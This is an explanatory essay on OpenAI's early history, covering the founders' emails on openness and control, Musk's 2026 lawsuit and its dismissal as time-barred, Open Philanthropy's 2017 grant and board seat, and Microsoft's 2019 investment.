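In the announcement, OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and to share any patents with the world. Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded the other founders an email from someone whose name is redacted in the exhibit. The writer warned that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous and linked to a blog post explaining why.

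Sutskever summarised the argument that, if AI improves very abruptly and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He agreed, and wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes" in the short term, and perhaps the medium term. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

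OpenAI cites this exchange as proof that Musk knew the mission didn't require giving AGI away, and it is good evidence of that. But the main text of the March 2024 post cuts the quotation off just before the words about recruitment, which concern the people the announcement was meant to attract. A researcher considering offers in December 2015 could reasonably have taken openness for a principle, while at least one founder thought of it partly as a temporary hiring strategy.

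Within three months, the founders were ready to share part of their reservation about openness with a journalist. In March 2016 Brockman cleared with Musk some answers for a fact-checker at Wired magazine. One answer, which didn't mention recruitment, was that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

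### The for-profit plan and the "AGI dictatorship"

Money soon became a harder problem than openness. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included OpenAI promoting Microsoft's cloud service. Musk wrote that this made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics chips within two months. In July he proposed going from 600 chips to 5,000, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He thought the hardware for AGI could ultimately cost less than $10 billion.

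Sutskever also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and saw a chance of AGI in as little as four, given the right algorithm. Robotics was still far from solved by 2020, but at the time such forecasts made it seem urgent to find a structure that could raise billions.

After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman noted that Musk thought the nonprofit structure had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later, he outlined a sequence for Musk: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit combining research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. OpenAI didn't announce a for-profit arm until March 2019.

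On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event", and the founders spent the next six weeks negotiating. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, the post of chief executive and, at first, four board seats to the other founders' three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and that he expected to have a quarter of the influence on a board of 16. In its December 2024 timeline OpenAI calls this a demand for "absolute control", which is harsher than what Musk had written. The other founders worried that he might never give up control.

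Brockman and Sutskever first raised this through Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. On 28 August she told Musk that they had one non-negotiable condition, an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and asked Zilis to encourage them to start a company. In mid-September his wealth manager registered a new corporation to become OpenAI's for-profit.

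On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with sole control of AGI, whatever his current intentions. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would therefore be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

The letter was critical of both Altman and its writers, who asked him why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they hadn't pushed on control earlier because they thought their own equity was good enough. People seldom invent admissions like that, so the rest of the letter is easier to believe.

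Musk answered within ten minutes that he'd had enough. They could leave and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He would stop funding them until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool paying for their start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk can cite this exchange as evidence that he made the nonprofit a condition of his money and that Altman agreed. OpenAI answers that Musk had spent the summer negotiating a for-profit, and went back to the nonprofit only when he couldn't have the for-profit on his terms. It also says that he withheld funding during the talks and that Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries.

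Two days later Zilis relayed word from Altman that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had joined OpenAI's board that year, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million. This is Zilis's summary of what Altman said about Karnofsky, who had made no firm commitment, so the details may be unreliable. It is still a rare record of a funder's private opinion reaching the founders while they were deciding what OpenAI should be. Brockman and Sutskever had already told Zilis that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, and it is unclear whether Karnofsky influenced them.

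### Musk leaves

In January 2018 the founders considered raising money by selling a digital currency. The idea worried some of the safety team, and Musk refused to support it. He had just seen a chart from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla. It showed Google far ahead of every other institution in papers submitted to a leading conference. Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

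Karpathy thought that a lab too poor to compete might make things worse by publishing, because Google could copy its advances. The most promising option he saw was to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk forwarded this, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". Fear of Google had been a reason to start OpenAI in 2015 as an independent nonprofit that shared its research, but less than three years later Musk was using that fear to argue for putting it inside Tesla. Brockman disagreed and wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit. He argued that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", so OpenAI should refuse a reckless race.

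OpenAI says its staff didn't want to work at Tesla. Semafor, which interviewed eight people familiar with the events, also describes a power struggle in which Brockman and others opposed a takeover by Musk. Musk left the board in February.

Musk kept hearing from OpenAI privately. In March Zilis, whom Altman was willing to have on the board, told Musk it seemed best for her to stay off it for now and "be an ambiguous advisor" to OpenAI instead. In the same email she passed on Altman's latest fundraising plans. A year later Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement of OpenAI LP, a company that would cap its investors' returns and answer to the nonprofit's board. In the draft, OpenAI said it needed billions and hadn't been able to raise them as a nonprofit. It said it had considered becoming a for-profit but feared that this would mean giving up the mission. The draft gave the date of Musk's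 departure without a reason and didn't mention the fight over who would be in charge. According to OpenAI, Musk's only feedback was to ask it to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.

### The trial

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the trial concerned two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business without his knowledge. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted Altman removed from the board and $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023. Its lawyers also argued that his donations had come without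 conditions and that competing with Google DeepMind had made the restructuring necessary (The Decoder, 2026).

Both sides had agreed that the jury would only advise the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). The court in Oakland heard three weeks of evidence in April and May 2026, including testimony from Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In closing, Musk's lawyer told the jurors that OpenAI couldn't win unless they believed Altman. OpenAI's lawyer answered that all the documents corroborated Altman and none corroborated Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. That claim was too strong, because although the emails undercut the idea that Musk opposed any for-profit, they also contain his demand that the others commit to the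 nonprofit and Altman's cheerful reply.

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims. **Neither the jury nor the judge decided the merits.** Under the verdict form, jurors had to consider the time limits first and skip the remaining questions if they found the claims late. No court has ruled on whether the founders made a binding charitable promise or broke one.

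The cut-off dates fell between August and November 2021 for two counts and in August 2022 for the third. The correspondence supports both sides on timing. Musk saw the draft about the capped-profit company in March 2019, well before any of those dates, but he texted Altman to complain of a "bait and switch" in October 2022, after all of them. Gonzalez Rogers said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

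The exhibits are more useful than the verdict for studying the founders' relationships, but they are incomplete. Parts of several emails are redacted, including most of Brockman's message about the path to a for-profit. Copies of the same emails also differ. OpenAI's version of the September 2017 argument gives all three replies the same time, 2:17 p.m., while the court's version shows Altman answering the next morning.

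Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. He can't ordinarily do that until the trial court has finished the whole case, and his antitrust and other competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still open. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. By August Judge Gonzalez Rogers hadn't granted one and Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law firm's review of the court record. She has appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate every claim that doesn't yet have a final judgment, MLex (2026) reported. xAI filed an appeal in July, but in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets.

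## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. The deal gave Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance.

OpenAI had first asked only for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Neither side seems to have bargained hard. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later summed up Altman's attitude in an online discussion as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not". Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research, and help connect OpenAI with groups such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute,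 which Open Philanthropy also funded.

The money was secondary to the partnership. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a company that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It expected such companies to determine whether safety researchers could do useful work in industry, and thought a partnership would make safety research more respectable and improve career prospects in the field. It judged that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors".

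Two of those advisers were Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and were Karnofsky's housemates. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, along with Karnofsky's engagement to Amodei's sister Daniela, in two sentences near the end of the write-up. Most people in the field would have included OpenAI in a list of leading labs in 2017, so the advisers probably didn't do much to distort Open Philanthropy's judgement that it was one. But Open Philanthropy also called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us", and people can easily overestimate how much their friends, and their friends' colleagues, share their values.

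The write-up did mention one disagreement. When OpenAI launched, Open Philanthropy thought it was too confident that spreading AI widely would make the technology safer, but by 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear difference between their views. The grant can't have caused this convergence, because OpenAI's founders had already agreed privately in January 2016 to become less open.

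The tie between the families predated Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz has thanked Daniela Amodei for "luring" Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Karnofsky was then running GiveWell, which he had started after leaving the hedge fund Bridgewater. Moskovitz added that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned AI to the couple. Although he was writing a tribute, funders rarely say so plainly that one acquaintance changed what they funded.

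### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Five years before the grant, Karnofsky publicly argued against funding this kind of work. He had first heard about the risks of AI in 2007 from people who later became part of effective altruism, and they pointed him to Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI. He enjoyed their company and found the subject fascinating, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he assumed the experts had good counter-arguments and weren't bothering to make them.

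In 2012 Karnofsky published his objections at length and suggested what the missing counter-argument might be. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an "agent" that pursues goals of its own accord. Karnofsky thought it could instead be a "tool" that gives people information and leaves them to act. His friends in technical fields, outside MIRI's circle, had often found this idea intuitive.

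Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked in machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues mostly ignored MIRI's topics, or feared looking unserious, without concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. He skimmed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published in 2014 and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, because it made much the same arguments as MIRI. But the book received a good deal of praise, Stuart Russell agreed with its central worry, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the researchers he read used his tool argument. Reports from the San Juan meeting in January 2015 then persuaded him that the strong counter-arguments he had imagined didn't exist.

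By September 2016 Karnofsky had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he called this change a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take up the issue. He also defended giving individuals that much weight, describing it as a deliberate part of how the organisation worked.

Karnofsky considered whether changes in his social circle had influenced him and judged them a "relatively minor" factor. His account partly supports this, because his specific prediction about how researchers would receive a book had proved wrong, which is better evidence than a friend's opinion. Friends had also encouraged his earlier scepticism. But he learned much of what researchers thought from people he knew, and his housemate Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, exposed him to more of the community's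 views.

He also concluded that he should treat a lack of expert endorsement as weaker evidence against an idea, and give more weight to arguments that interested the relevant people in effective altruism. This gave the circle more influence over him. It may have been the right approach to a subject with no established experts, but it also meant that a mainstream critic of the cause would have found it harder to persuade him in 2017 than in 2012.

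### The advisers and MIRI

The advisers' influence is easier to measure in Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. In 2016 the funder considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. To decide, it asked for five of MIRI's best recent results. All five came from an agenda called Agent Foundations, and four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check.

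Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda might matter. The reviewers admired one paper, but Open Philanthropy said its advisers thought the five results overall were comparable to one to three years' work by an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

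Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, a third of the larger figure, and chose the amount partly to signal its mixed opinion. The grant was still the largest MIRI had ever received, according to MIRI (2016).

The four advisers were Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared that June and set out a competing agenda based on machine learning. Open Philanthropy shared their intuition that safety research goes best alongside cutting-edge AI work, and based its grant to OpenAI on the same idea six months later.

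The outside reviewers, who had no such agenda to defend, were also mostly unimpressed, which supports the verdict on quality. But Open Philanthropy had asked them about MIRI's progress, and relied on its advisers and staff to judge whether the problems were worth solving. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest and had collaborated with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic of the four. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their reaction was weak evidence about the research.

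A year later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy reversed the decision and awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, in large part because of a single review. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that an unnamed machine-learning researcher, whom at least one close adviser rated as outstanding, had written very positively about "logical induction", MIRI's main result on logical uncertainty. Given its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was on balance still sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a more solid chance that the work would prove extremely valuable. It also worried less about what a large grant would signal, because it had made several others in the field.

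Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019, on the recommendation of a committee on effective altruism grants (Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*), and $7.7 million in 2020. The four general grants came to $14.6 million, just under half of what OpenAI received in a single grant.

The funder described the larger grant it had turned down and explained its reasons, so the counterfactual here is unusually clear. Doubts, largely from four advisers, cost MIRI about $1 million in the first year. One enthusiastic reader then helped raise its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million.

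### Disclosure after August 2017

Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most of its staff's ties to grantees five months after it announced the OpenAI grant. It cited privacy and a change in its thinking about which information was important to share. It also repeated Karnofsky's case for funding people it knew, but that case for making such grants doesn't justify keeping the connections private.

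The privacy argument has some force, since an engagement is a private matter and Daniela Amodei hadn't applied for a grant. Critics reply that readers can't allow for a conflict they don't know about, and that Open Philanthropy could now make a grant in the same circumstances without public disclosure. The ties to OpenAI grew closer after the policy changed. Daniela Amodei went to work there in 2018, while Karnofsky was a director, and she and her brother both became vice-presidents. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have added this to its page on the grant.

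Internal disclosure is a weaker safeguard when the person with the ties runs the organisation, as Karnofsky did. Moskovitz and Tuna could overrule him, but Moskovitz has written of "largely deferring" to Open Philanthropy's leadership on grants. He has also defended its record on openness, asking critics which foundations are more open. The blunt review of MIRI supports his defence, since few funders publish such reviews of organisations they fund. There is no evidence that the reaction to the OpenAI disclosures prompted the change of policy.

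### Did the grant speed OpenAI up?

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that Open Philanthropy had paid too much for its seat on OpenAI's board. Some people had called the $30 million grant a bargain because it was only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI. Hoffman replied that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have been getting something else, namely Open Philanthropy's public backing, which donors and job-seekers would later take as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined.

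One reader, who disclosed being friends with "the strongest link" between the two organisations, objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another pointed out that pledged money had not necessarily been received. Hoffman answered that if $30 million was a lot to OpenAI, the grant was more objectionable, because Open Philanthropy would then be helping to scale up a lab that he believed was making AI more dangerous.

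The second reader was right about the pledges. The grant was roughly a fifth of everything the nonprofit raised, based on the fundraising totals in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so a $10 million instalment would have covered nearly a third of that year's total. These figures make Hoffman's fallback argument stronger than the original one.

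Moskovitz disagrees that the money sped anything up, and hopes it slowed things down. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have gone back to investors before 2019 and created its for-profit arm sooner, or its first donors might have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started at "effectively 0%", since it was already more than a year old when it received the grant.

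Moskovitz and Karnofsky both have a stake in the answer, but private messages from the time support part of what they say. In January 2018 Greg Brockman told Musk that there was "very large appetite for investments" among the people OpenAI had been talking to, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Two months later Shivon Zilis reported that four or five large companies were interested in investing, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. Without the grant, OpenAI probably wouldn't have been short of money for long. But these messages came after its success at Dota 2, and investors might have been less eager in early 2017.

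A critic who debated this with Moskovitz compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With those made-up numbers, a lab with only the $30 million grant has a 26% chance of a breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). For a lab that can already afford 100 draws, the grant raises the chance from 63% to 73%. The grant matters less the more money a lab can get elsewhere, and the analogy doesn't show how much OpenAI could have raised. Moskovitz thought it was a bad analogy. He had been on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, and had seen investors pay for a good story and smaller milestones along the way.

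Even if OpenAI would have raised the money without the grant, it isn't clear whether the grant sped the lab up or slowed it down. If OpenAI had become a for-profit earlier, it could have raised far more than $30 million and moved towards products sooner, or it might have had less to show investors and raised less. The direct effect of the money was probably small compared with that of the billions that followed.

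Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI may have mattered more than its money. Many people in effective altruism went to work at OpenAI, some of them on making its models more capable. Even one defender of the grant has argued that their work affected the pace of AI far more than the $30 million did. Many would have gone anyway, for the salaries, the colleagues or the chance to work on safety at a leading lab. Nobody has surveyed them to find out how many took Open Philanthropy's backing into account.

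When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the grant, Karnofsky accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad if nothing else changes. But he thought OpenAI cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place, and called the claim that OpenAI had been a negative force "highly debatable". This counterfactual differs from Moskovitz's and is harder to test, because it requires a guess about a hypothetical company.

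### What Karnofsky did with the board seat

Karnofsky was still a director in March 2019, when OpenAI listed its eight board members in the draft announcement of its capped-profit company. He was one of five who didn't work at OpenAI. Moskovitz says Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure what more he could legally share, and noted that it is hard to show what any one director changed.

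Some of OpenAI's decisions in those years fit what Karnofsky wanted. In its April 2018 charter, it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. When it set up the capped-profit company, it allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, and barred those directors from voting on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Overseeing governance was part of Karnofsky's job, so he may well have influenced these decisions. But he isn't credited with any of them in the published emails, and other people at OpenAI, including Brockman, had similar ideas.

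The only evidence of Karnofsky's view of the for-profit plan is Zilis's secondhand report, from September 2017, that he disliked it. The report gives only the name "Holden", which Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* took to mean Karnofsky. Eighteen months later, OpenAI created a for-profit arm. Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board at the time, but how he voted isn't public.

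Open Philanthropy had planned to answer some of these questions itself through informal yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years, to assess whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. It doesn't seem to have published the final review, if it carried one out. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he now has another interest in how people judge OpenAI. He still believes in working from the inside. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for others to adopt.

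Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei had helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director the same year, and some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. In November 2023 she was one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days and Toner left the board. If Karnofsky did recommend her, the grant contributed to Altman's removal more than six years after Open Philanthropy announced it.

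## Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

The list of donors that OpenAI published in December 2015 included Amazon's cloud business, AWS, but not Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, noticed within hours and asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft. He was trying to get Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to catch up with AWS. By early 2023 he had committed $13 billion to OpenAI.

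Most of the evidence about what happened in between comes from Musk v. Altman, in which Microsoft was also a defendant. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. Musk's lawyers selected them, but one of the most important emails had already become public in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

### An expensive customer

In August 2016 OpenAI was getting $50 million of computing from AWS for $10 million, and the contract was about to expire. In an internal slide deck, Microsoft's staff described OpenAI as a prestigious customer whose name would create a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics chips. Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft, and asked if Musk had any reason not to like the company. Musk replied that he slightly preferred Nadella to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Altman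 was already annoyed with Amazon's terms and unimpressed by its technology, so Musk's opinion of Bezos was probably not decisive. The deal went ahead that autumn, after Microsoft dropped the promotional conditions that Musk hated.

In June 2017 Musk spoke to Nadella directly and asked for much more, including 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips to train OpenAI's Dota 2 software. Nadella promised to discuss the request with his cloud team, and Musk told colleagues there was a good chance Microsoft would agree. When OpenAI's software beat a professional player that August, Nadella sent his congratulations. Altman replied with a request for computing worth about $300 million at list prices, only some of which OpenAI could pay for.

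Jason Zander, who ran Azure, calculated that the deal would need to bring in at least $500 million in extra revenue, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. He told Nadella he wouldn't "take a complete bath" on it. Microsoft refused, and OpenAI, which had been founded to counter Google, bought the computing for Dota from Google instead.

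Altman tried again that winter, offering to share OpenAI's technology with Microsoft's Xbox division in return for more support. PC Gamer reported that the Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the extra $35–50 million of computing. In January 2018 Nadella told his executives that Musk was "telling everyone" OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. He thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than anyone at Microsoft, but complained that Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from it.

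Microsoft's executives didn't believe in OpenAI's breakthroughs. Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of one, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "highly skeptical". Eric Horvitz, who had helped to organise the San Juan meeting in 2015, had suggested to Greg Brockman over Skype that the two companies work on extending human intellect with AI instead of beating humans at games. The call was friendly, but Horvitz didn't sense much interest. He suspected that OpenAI had chosen Dota to show how AI could "crush humans", in line with Musk's wish to make people worry about it.

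The executives did worry about losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott thought OpenAI might leave "in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way out. Zander's worst case, quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026), was that OpenAI would then produce a big innovation and share it with a competitor. Even so, they didn't think keeping OpenAI was worth the price. Musk's personal access to Nadella had won OpenAI a hearing, and his forecasts of AGI had reached Microsoft's top executives, but neither persuaded the company to provide the money.

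### Reid Hoffman and the question about donors

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left OpenAI's board, Altman told Microsoft about a plan for a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. On 7 March, Scott wrote to Nadella and others that he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. He couldn't imagine that, "ideologically", they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could then build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

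Musk's lawyers treated this as evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission. In court in May 2026, Scott gave a narrower explanation, GeekWire reported. He said he was asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue such plans, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. Scott seems to have been asking about more than legal standing, since his email mentioned "donors" in the plural and ideology, though it makes sense that he would have thought of Hoffman first.

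Later that year, Scott had dinner at the Flea Street Cafe in Menlo Park with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. Scott learned there that Hoffman, the donor he had wondered about, knew of OpenAI's commercial plans, was investing in its new for-profit arm and was joining the nonprofit's board. Altman was leaving Y Combinator to run OpenAI full time, and wanted to raise $500 million through a company that would cap its investors' returns.

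In October 2022, Altman told Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that Hoffman had been "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done" and had supported OpenAI when no one else would, according to an exchange published in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Altman was writing privately to people who knew what had happened, which makes the claim more credible. But he was also defending Hoffman to Sutskever, who felt betrayed because Hoffman had just co-founded a rival, Inflection AI, with DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Altman didn't explain how Hoffman had helped.

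Scott's testimony suggests that Hoffman's investment may have reassured a friend at Microsoft who had doubts. That reassurance can't have been enough, because Scott also testified that Microsoft was still far from committing after the dinner. Hoffman may have kept the talks from ending in 2018, but the reasons for spending $1 billion appear in documents from June 2019.

Hoffman's position was awkward because he was a director of Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and, until March 2023, a director of OpenAI. According to GeekWire, he gave up the OpenAI seat because of potential conflicts with his other AI investments. A year later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and signed a licensing deal with Inflection reportedly worth $650 million.

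### "Thoughts on OpenAI"

Internal Tech Emails' *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2024) reproduces the opening of a long email that Scott sent to Nadella and Bill Gates under the same title on 12 June 2019. Scott admitted that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing at games. The labs had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate. When he looked into the gaps between Google and Microsoft in training models, he "got very, very worried".

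Confino (2024) reported in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft had needed about six months to train one such model because its infrastructure wasn't good enough, and that Scott thought the company was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded Scott's email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this". Gates disagreed and, according to Nadella, wanted Microsoft to build its own AI.

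Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. In the memo, Scott wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that doing so alone would be slow and risky because of gaps in talent. He also wanted a customer whose demands on Azure would show what Microsoft needed to build. The board agreed, and the companies announced the deal in July. Musk's lawyers say the board had first approved $2 billion, and that Microsoft halved the amount, hoping a smaller sum would press OpenAI to commercialise.

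### AGI, Google or the cloud

The evidence that Nadella invested because he believed in AGI is thin. He and Altman both spoke of grand ambitions in the announcement, but it was Altman who called AGI the most important technological development in human history. Eighteen months earlier, Microsoft's executives had dismissed talk of an AGI breakthrough. Microsoft also accepted terms under which it would lose access to future models if OpenAI's board declared that OpenAI had built AGI. If Microsoft had expected AGI soon, it would have been giving away the most valuable part of the deal. Nadella and Scott held the more modest belief that large language models were more promising than other approaches.

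Fear of Google explains the timing better. Scott's email and the board memo are both about Google, and neither was written with Musk's lawsuit in mind. According to People Matters, Nadella said in court that Google had been Microsoft's main AI competitor since it bought DeepMind. But the same fear could equally have supported Gates's plan to build everything in-house. To prefer OpenAI, Nadella also had to think that its researchers could do what Microsoft's couldn't, at least in the time available.

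The prospect of cloud revenue had attracted Microsoft since 2016, though it hadn't been enough to justify the Dota request. In July 2019 Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure than from its capped return on the investment. That forecast has proved good. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the fiscal year to June 2026, according to CentrumXP, a Polish technology site. Corden (2026) puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. But hardly anyone at Microsoft expected such sums in 2019, so they are weak evidence of why it invested.

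The deal also became possible because OpenAI had set up a capped-profit company, which let it sell Microsoft a share of its profits and a licence to its technology. In 2018 it could offer only publicity, at a large cost to Microsoft. On balance, fear of Google seems to have made Nadella want a deal in 2019, and the prospect of cloud revenue helped Hood accept the price.

### A veto without a board seat

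Microsoft became a limited partner in OpenAI's for-profit arm, supplying capital while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. But under the partnership agreement, OpenAI needed the limited partners' approval for "Major Decisions", including changes to its structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority vote, weighted by how much each partner had contributed.

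Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so the other partners could never form a majority without it. If Microsoft's 85% was $1 billion, the others had contributed about $176 million and would have needed more than $1 billion to outvote it. Microsoft's share later reached 98%.

Microsoft's rights let it block certain decisions at OpenAI but not propose any, and it had no vote on who ran the company or sat on its board. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deals, testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. Musk's lawyers said that the rights still amounted to control. Wetter's testimony doesn't settle whether they did, because OpenAI had little reason to submit plans that it expected Microsoft to reject.

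The rights mattered most in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can weigh a public mission against profit. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to make the change, so Microsoft could bargain over its future stake while OpenAI faced that deadline.

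### What the money changed in OpenAI's research

Along with the investment, Microsoft agreed to build OpenAI a supercomputer and became its only cloud supplier. The supercomputer was ready within six months, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, a large language model. Such models learn to produce text by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of writing. Sutskever told the jury why this kind of funding matters: "If there is no funding, there is no big computer" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*).

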